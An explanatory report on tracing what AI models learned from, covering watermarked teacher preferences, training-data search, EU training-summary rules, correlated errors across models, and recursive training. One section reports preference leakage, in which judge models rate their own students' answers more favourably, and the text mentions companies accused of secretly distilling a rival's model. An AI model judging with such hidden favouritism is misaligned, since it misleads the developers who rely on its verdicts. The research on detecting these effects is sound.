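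The test is easier if the teacher's owner has planted something distinctive to look for. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li et al., 2026) did this for students that never see any of the teacher's text, because they write their own answers and the teacher only scores them. The researchers picked arbitrary preferences, such as one style of quotation mark over another or one of two equally valid ways to solve a programming problem. The teacher added 5% of the maximum score to good answers that followed the preference and subtracted 5% from good answers that did the opposite.

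The students learned the preferences. When trained with one preference at a time, a Llama student followed it 18 to 65 percentage points more often than a student trained on ordinary scores, and a smaller Qwen student followed it 6 to 12 points more often. The effect on accuracy ranged from a 0.3-point loss to a 2.1-point gain. Li and colleagues then used only queries to identify all eight students they had trained with several preferences at once. They set the detection threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%, and none of 40 unrelated models crossed it. Forty models are too few to confirm a rate that low, because a test with a true rate of 7% would still flag none of them about one time in twenty.

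### Which documents produced an answer

An investigator with a model's training data can search it for the words of one of the model's answers. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this across trillions of tokens. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. A program can find any phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens. The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, then ranks the documents that contain them.

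Small changes in wording can defeat this method. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on programs with renamed variables. Changing "price" to "cost" throughout a program breaks long matches at every occurrence, leaving short pieces that many other documents share. OLMoTrace did better than the paper's own method on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower on a 100-point scale that rewards ranking the true source first.

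Even an exact match shows only that the words were in the training data, not that they affected the answer. The direct way to find out would be to remove the document, train the model again and compare the answers, but nobody can afford to do this for every document. Influence estimates approximate the result. Let g_z be the gradient for a training document, which lists how much the loss on that document changes with each parameter, and let g_a be the gradient for the answer. A training step of size η on the document changes the loss on the answer by approximately

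−η (g_a · g_z)

The dot stands for the inner product, as in the theorem on subliminal learning. Suppose a model has two parameters, g_a is (1, 2) and η = 0.1. Training on a document with gradient (2, 1) lowers the loss by 0.4, which makes the answer more likely. A document with gradient (2, −1) has no effect, and one with gradient (−1, 0) makes the answer less likely.

Long and Paulo used estimates of influence to choose which random numbers to leave out when they strengthened a model's preference for elephants. Influence is harder to estimate for a large model's factual knowledge. The formula describes one small training step, but training takes many, each starting from different parameters. If a thousand pages give the same date for a battle, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so the fact has no single source.

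### Where the trail ends

When a model learns from another model's output, text matching and influence estimates can trace a fact only as far as that output. Suppose a teacher learned a solvent's boiling point from a chemist's handbook, and a student learned it from the teacher's answer. Both methods would lead to the teacher's answer, but neither would show whether the teacher had learned the number or made it up. To find the handbook, an investigator would also need the teacher's training data, which may belong to another company.

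Some kinds of distillation leave even less evidence. When the student learns from soft targets, the teacher's influence lies in probabilities that may never have appeared as text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text itself, so a text search would lead back to the student.

A developer can keep generated examples traceable by storing the source with each one. *It's All Training*, for instance, based its questions and answers on particular passages from Wikipedia. If a developer records the passage, an investigator who finds the generated example can check it against the article to see whether the teacher represented the article correctly.

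### What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. Its section on synthetic data covers both distillation and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, so it would apply even to a student model that had received only scores from its teacher.

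Developers must name any general-purpose model on the market that they used to generate training data, and link to its own summary where one exists. For other models, including unreleased ones of their own, they must provide some information, which may include a general description of the training data. If every developer did this, a reader could follow the links from a student model to its teacher, and then to that teacher's own teachers.

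The template leaves several gaps. Developers must disclose which of three broad ranges the total amount of text falls into, the highest being anything above 10 trillion tokens, but not how much of the training data is synthetic. The synthetic-data section doesn't cover generated text that a web crawl picks up by accident. It also doesn't cover published collections of another model's answers. Developers list those with other public datasets, where they don't have to name the model that wrote them.

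OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2 September 2026) names only some of the models used to produce the training data. OpenAI says it generated synthetic text, images, video and audio with its own models, "including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4". GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are two of the models that mentioned goblins too often, so someone testing GPT-6 Astra could look for the same habit. OpenAI also used "specialized internal and third-party models" for tasks such as reasoning, coding and safety, but it does not name them. It gives no amounts and does not link to the earlier models' summaries.

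Developers who build a model by modifying another one must also name the original model. For example, Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for its Ministral 3 8B models lists Mistral Small 3.1.

### Compliance in late 2026

The obligation has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before the obligation began have until August 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

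Compliance was slow at first. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, after what they call an exhaustive search. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of them work, continued the search and had found 39 by early August, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, and 46 models that probably need one but for which the lab could not find any.

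The lab grades each summary on transparency and on usefulness to people who want to act on it. GPT-6 Astra's summary received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and DeepSeek-V4's received a D+ for both. The top grades went to two models from PleIAs, the company that took part in *It's All Training*. In August, the lab criticised ambiguous wording in many summaries, including in the sections on synthetic data. Its December list has no summary from Moonshot or Alibaba, two of the companies accused of secretly distilling Claude, but their models aren't among the 46 either.

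The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

The AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the template correctly and order corrections, but the Commission says it will not check whether a model trained on specific content. A company that had secretly distilled a rival's model could leave out the rival's name. The rival might discover the omission by finding a watermark trace, or an employee might report it through the AI Office's whistleblower tool.

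## Why agreement between models can mislead

People who can't find out what a model learned from can still ask a second model the same question and compare the answers. A match is informative only if the two models tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, an answer they agree on is right 98.8% of the time. If the second model always copies the first, the figure stays at 90%. If it copies the first on 60% of questions and answers the rest independently, the figure is 93.1%.

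### How many sources a group of models is worth

Researchers measure this dependence with ρ, the correlation between two models' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always err together. In the example of partial copying, it is 0.6. If n models have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. Five models with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5.

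The formula comes from averaging estimates. If n independent estimates each have an error variance of σ², their average has a variance of σ²/n, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Shared errors don't cancel, so the variance rises to σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the formula. The formula is only a rough guide for majority votes.

| Correlation | 2 models | 5 models | 9 models | Upper limit |
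|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

*Number of independent models that a group is worth.*

The upper limit is 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.6, even a thousand models are worth fewer than two independent ones.

### How often models make the same mistake

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. A judgement counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation where the models had similar error rates but erred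 independently, the vote was right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items.

People often disagreed about these items too, so some of the models' "errors" are defensible readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent models.

Studies of other tasks have found similar or higher correlations. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, on a mixture of standard tests and on the harder MMLU-Pro. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasts of real events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

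| Task | Models | Correlation | Five such models are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 15 | 0.38 | 2.0 |
| Mixture of standard tests | 15 | 0.46 | 1.8 |
| Numerical estimates | 15 | 0.64–0.67 | 1.4 |
| Forecasts | 3 | 0.74–0.82 | 1.2–1.3 |

The forecasting figure probably overstates the problem. A forecasting error is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so an upset nobody could have foreseen counts as an error for every model.

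*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if the models had picked wrong options at random. Among 71 models on another set, it was 60%, compared with 33%. These percentages are not correlations, so they can't go into the formula. Some of the agreement above chance may come from wrong options that would tempt anyone. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

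In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Correlations between pairs of models' errors don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong. In one case, all three miss the first question, and each also misses a different one of the other three. In a second case, no model misses the first question, and a different pair of models misses each of the other three. Every pair has exactly one error in common in both cases, so the correlations are identical, even though all three models fail together only in the first case.

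Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed the same 17, or 5.2%. A calculation from the pairwise correlations had predicted about 2%. Seventeen is a small number, and some shared failures may come from flaws in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes questions on which nearly all of 37 models gave the same answer, which was marked wrong because the test was flawed.

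### Common ancestry and common web data

Two models may share mistakes because they have a common ancestor, such as a base model or teacher. They may also have learned separately from the same web pages. Choosing models from different families can reduce the first problem but does little about the second.

Belonging to the same family explains only a small part of why models agree. In the larger of Kim and colleagues' two sets, coming from the same company raised agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. Models with neither in common still agreed about 40% of the time. Kohli found an average correlation of about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and the most strongly correlated pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different families.

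Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, they both accept a share of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two related models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Together, they will both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26 and the shared errors to 8.2%. If the replacement is slightly worse and accepts 25% of false claims, the shared errors rise to 9.5%.

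This is close to what the researchers found when they read verdicts from the models' internal activity. Choosing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the verdicts another way, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Shared training data is a plausible cause of much of the rest. Developers trained early GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi models all partly on Common Crawl (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026, *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*). Developers have published much less about their data since 2023. A 2022 study of automated decisions about people, *Picking on the Same Person*, found that sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same individuals, while sharing a base model had mixed effects.

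Models also agree about invented concepts, which they couldn't have learned about from web pages. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), 13 models wrote multiple-choice questions about such concepts and answered one another's questions. They chose the intended answer 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and did better on questions from their own model family. Some of this may be skill at spotting which option the question writer intended. Older models such as GPT-NeoX couldn't identify the intended answers, but some newer ones could even before being fine-tuned as chatbots.

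None of these studies fully separates the effects of shared ancestry from those of shared training data. Doing so would require knowing what each model trained on, including any secret distillation. Hard questions and similar training methods could also cause models to make the same errors.

### When a judge grades its own students

Developers often have one model judge another's answers. If the judge also wrote the other model's training text, it tends to favour that model, an effect called preference leakage.

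In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. They gave two of these student models the same test questions and had each student's teacher choose the better of the two answers.

The score measures the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. Suppose GPT-4o and Gemini each pick their own student in 60% of comparisons. GPT-4o's student then wins 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini does, an average of 50%. Since 60% is a fifth more than 50%, the score is 20%.

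With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with students based on a larger Qwen model. GPT-4o and Llama could still be biased, because two judges with the same bias would also score zero.

The researchers also varied the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training text, using GPT and Gemini models:

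| Who wrote the student's training text | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge | 23.6% |
| Another student of the judge | 19.3% or 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from an older or newer series by the same company | 2.8% |

The second row has two results, one for the original prompts and one for new prompts. The bias was almost as strong when the judge's influence had passed through an intermediate model, and an outsider would find that influence hard to trace.

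Judges did no better than guessing when asked to recognise their own students' answers. But the answers did contain traces of the teacher, because a small classifier could correctly pick a student's teacher out of three 82% of the time. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini roughly halved, from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was weakest for questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

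The main experiment had no human ratings, so it shows that judges rate their own students more favourably than other judges do, but not what a fair result would be. A user who sees a teacher model praise its own student should not count the two as separate sources.

### Models that train on each other's output

Models can also become more alike after their release, as each developer collects text that other companies' models have put on the web. Vu and colleagues tested this with two copies of a small Llama model. They fine-tuned one on science questions and the other on school mathematics, and both on the same collection of books. In each of 15 generations, they trained the models on original data, on text that both had generated, or on an equal mixture. This table gives the test loss, where lower is better:

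| Model and test | At the start | Original data only | Half generated | All generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model on mathematics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

With the equal mixture, each model improved a lot at the other's subject and lost almost no ability in its own. Generated text helped here because it covered material the receiving model had not seen.

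The models' answers also became more similar. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, similarity on science questions rose from 0.73 to 0.88 when the models trained on the equal mixture, but fell to 0.70 when they trained only on original data. On the books, similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.59 even when the models never trained on each other's text. This is direct but small-scale evidence that shared training data alone can make models more alike.

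Exchanging text can therefore make each model more accurate but their agreement less informative. The experiment used only small models, and the generated text was always about the two models' own subjects. Models trained on much the same web text have less to learn from one another.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether using more models slows the damage from repeated training on model output. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of OPT-125m, the model used in the best-known collapse experiment. In each of ten rounds, they pooled the models' output, shuffled it, and divided it equally among them for the next round.

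A single model had the lowest average perplexity over the first three rounds, but four models did best over all ten. Sixteen models started out worst, because each had so little text to train on, but they improved while the single model deteriorated. When the models were almost three times as large, sixteen did best over the ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text narrowed the differences, but the pattern stayed much the same.

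Adding models also meant training each one on less text, which limits the damage once the text is poor. After further checks, Hodel and West concluded that this did not fully explain the benefit. Their models differed only in which random part of the text they started with, and after the first round they all learned from the same pool. The experiment did not measure whether rare facts survived. The theorem on networks of models also still applies, so a group that trains only on its own output eventually drifts from the truth, however many models it has.

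### Knowledge collapse among people

Hodel and West use "knowledge collapse" to mean that what a society knows shrinks to a limited and possibly inaccurate set of ideas. Andrew Peterson, whose work Vu and colleagues cite, has argued that people's reliance on AI could cause it. Models mostly produce typical material, and reading an AI summary takes less effort than finding the sources. People who read only the summary don't see the unusual ideas it leaves out and don't pass them on, so later readers and models have less to learn from.

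Suppose 5% of the sources on a topic mention a minority view. If 100 people each read one source at random, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them comes across it. If 90 of them instead read the same summary, which omits the view, the chance falls to 40%. But if the summary includes it, all 90 learn about it. The argument therefore depends on AI summaries being narrower than what people would otherwise have read, which may be false for someone who would have read only the first search result.

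It also assumes that people don't use the time they save to read more widely, and that they underestimate what they are missing. Peterson acknowledges that people, unlike models, can choose what they learn from and may seek out unusual sources if they think it is worth the effort. They are less likely to do so if a summary contains no hint of what was left out.

Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, add that people and institutions select which generated text persists, so the narrowing is not automatic. The narrowing could also happen without anyone retraining a model. They cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which writers with access to AI ideas produced stories that readers rated more creative but that were more alike. The result supports the first step of Peterson's argument, but most such experiments cover single sessions and can't show a lasting loss of knowledge.

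### Chains of reports

A report that people only pass on can't be better supported at the end of the chain than at the start. Suppose a handbook is right about 99% of boiling points, and three models pass its figures along in a chain, each introducing errors into 2% of them. The last model's figures are right only about 93% of the time. Yet someone who finds the same figure in the handbook and all three models may think it has four independent sources, even though the models' figures all came from the handbook.

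A chemist who measures the boiling point and gets the handbook's figure adds support for it, because the measurement would probably have differed if the handbook were wrong. A measurement can also restore confidence in a figure that has been copied through many unreliable sources, since it doesn't rely on any of them. Looking the figure up again in the handbook would catch only copying errors. Verifiers provide the same kind of outside support when developers train models on generated text.

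People normally judge testimony partly by the competence and honesty of whoever gives it. Liapis and Panagopoulos argue that generated text weakens this habit by obscuring where a statement came from.

### How to test whether two sources are independent

The most direct test is to trace each answer to its origin. If two models cite different articles that both rely on one press release, the user has only one source. A model may not have learned a claim from the article it cites, but the user can still check that article.

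A user who regularly relies on two models can test them on questions with known answers in the same subject. Suppose one model gets 40 of 200 questions wrong and the other gets 30 wrong. If their errors were independent, both models would miss about 6 of the same questions (40 × 30 / 200). If they both miss 24, the correlation between their errors is about 0.63, and the two models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Some of the overlap may come from questions that are hard for everyone, so giving the same unusual wrong answer is stronger evidence of a common source than missing the same question.

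A user who doesn't know the correct answers can ask both models about a claim and its opposite, a method that Gorbett and colleagues propose. If both models accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they share an error. Depending on the setting, this method caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. It misses every case in which both models consistently give the same wrong answer, so passing the test doesn't prove that the models are independent.

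Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compare models' answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts. They measure how much better two models' answers compress together than separately, which reveals patterns the answers have in common. Among 38 models, pairs with fewer common patterns also shared fewer wrong answers, but the relationship was modest. Groups of five models chosen for having few common patterns gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups. The measure can help a developer choose models, but the relationship is too weak to show that a particular pair is independent.

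To check a single important fact, a different kind of source is usually more useful than a third model. A user can run the code, repeat the calculation, or read the court ruling instead of asking another chatbot about it.
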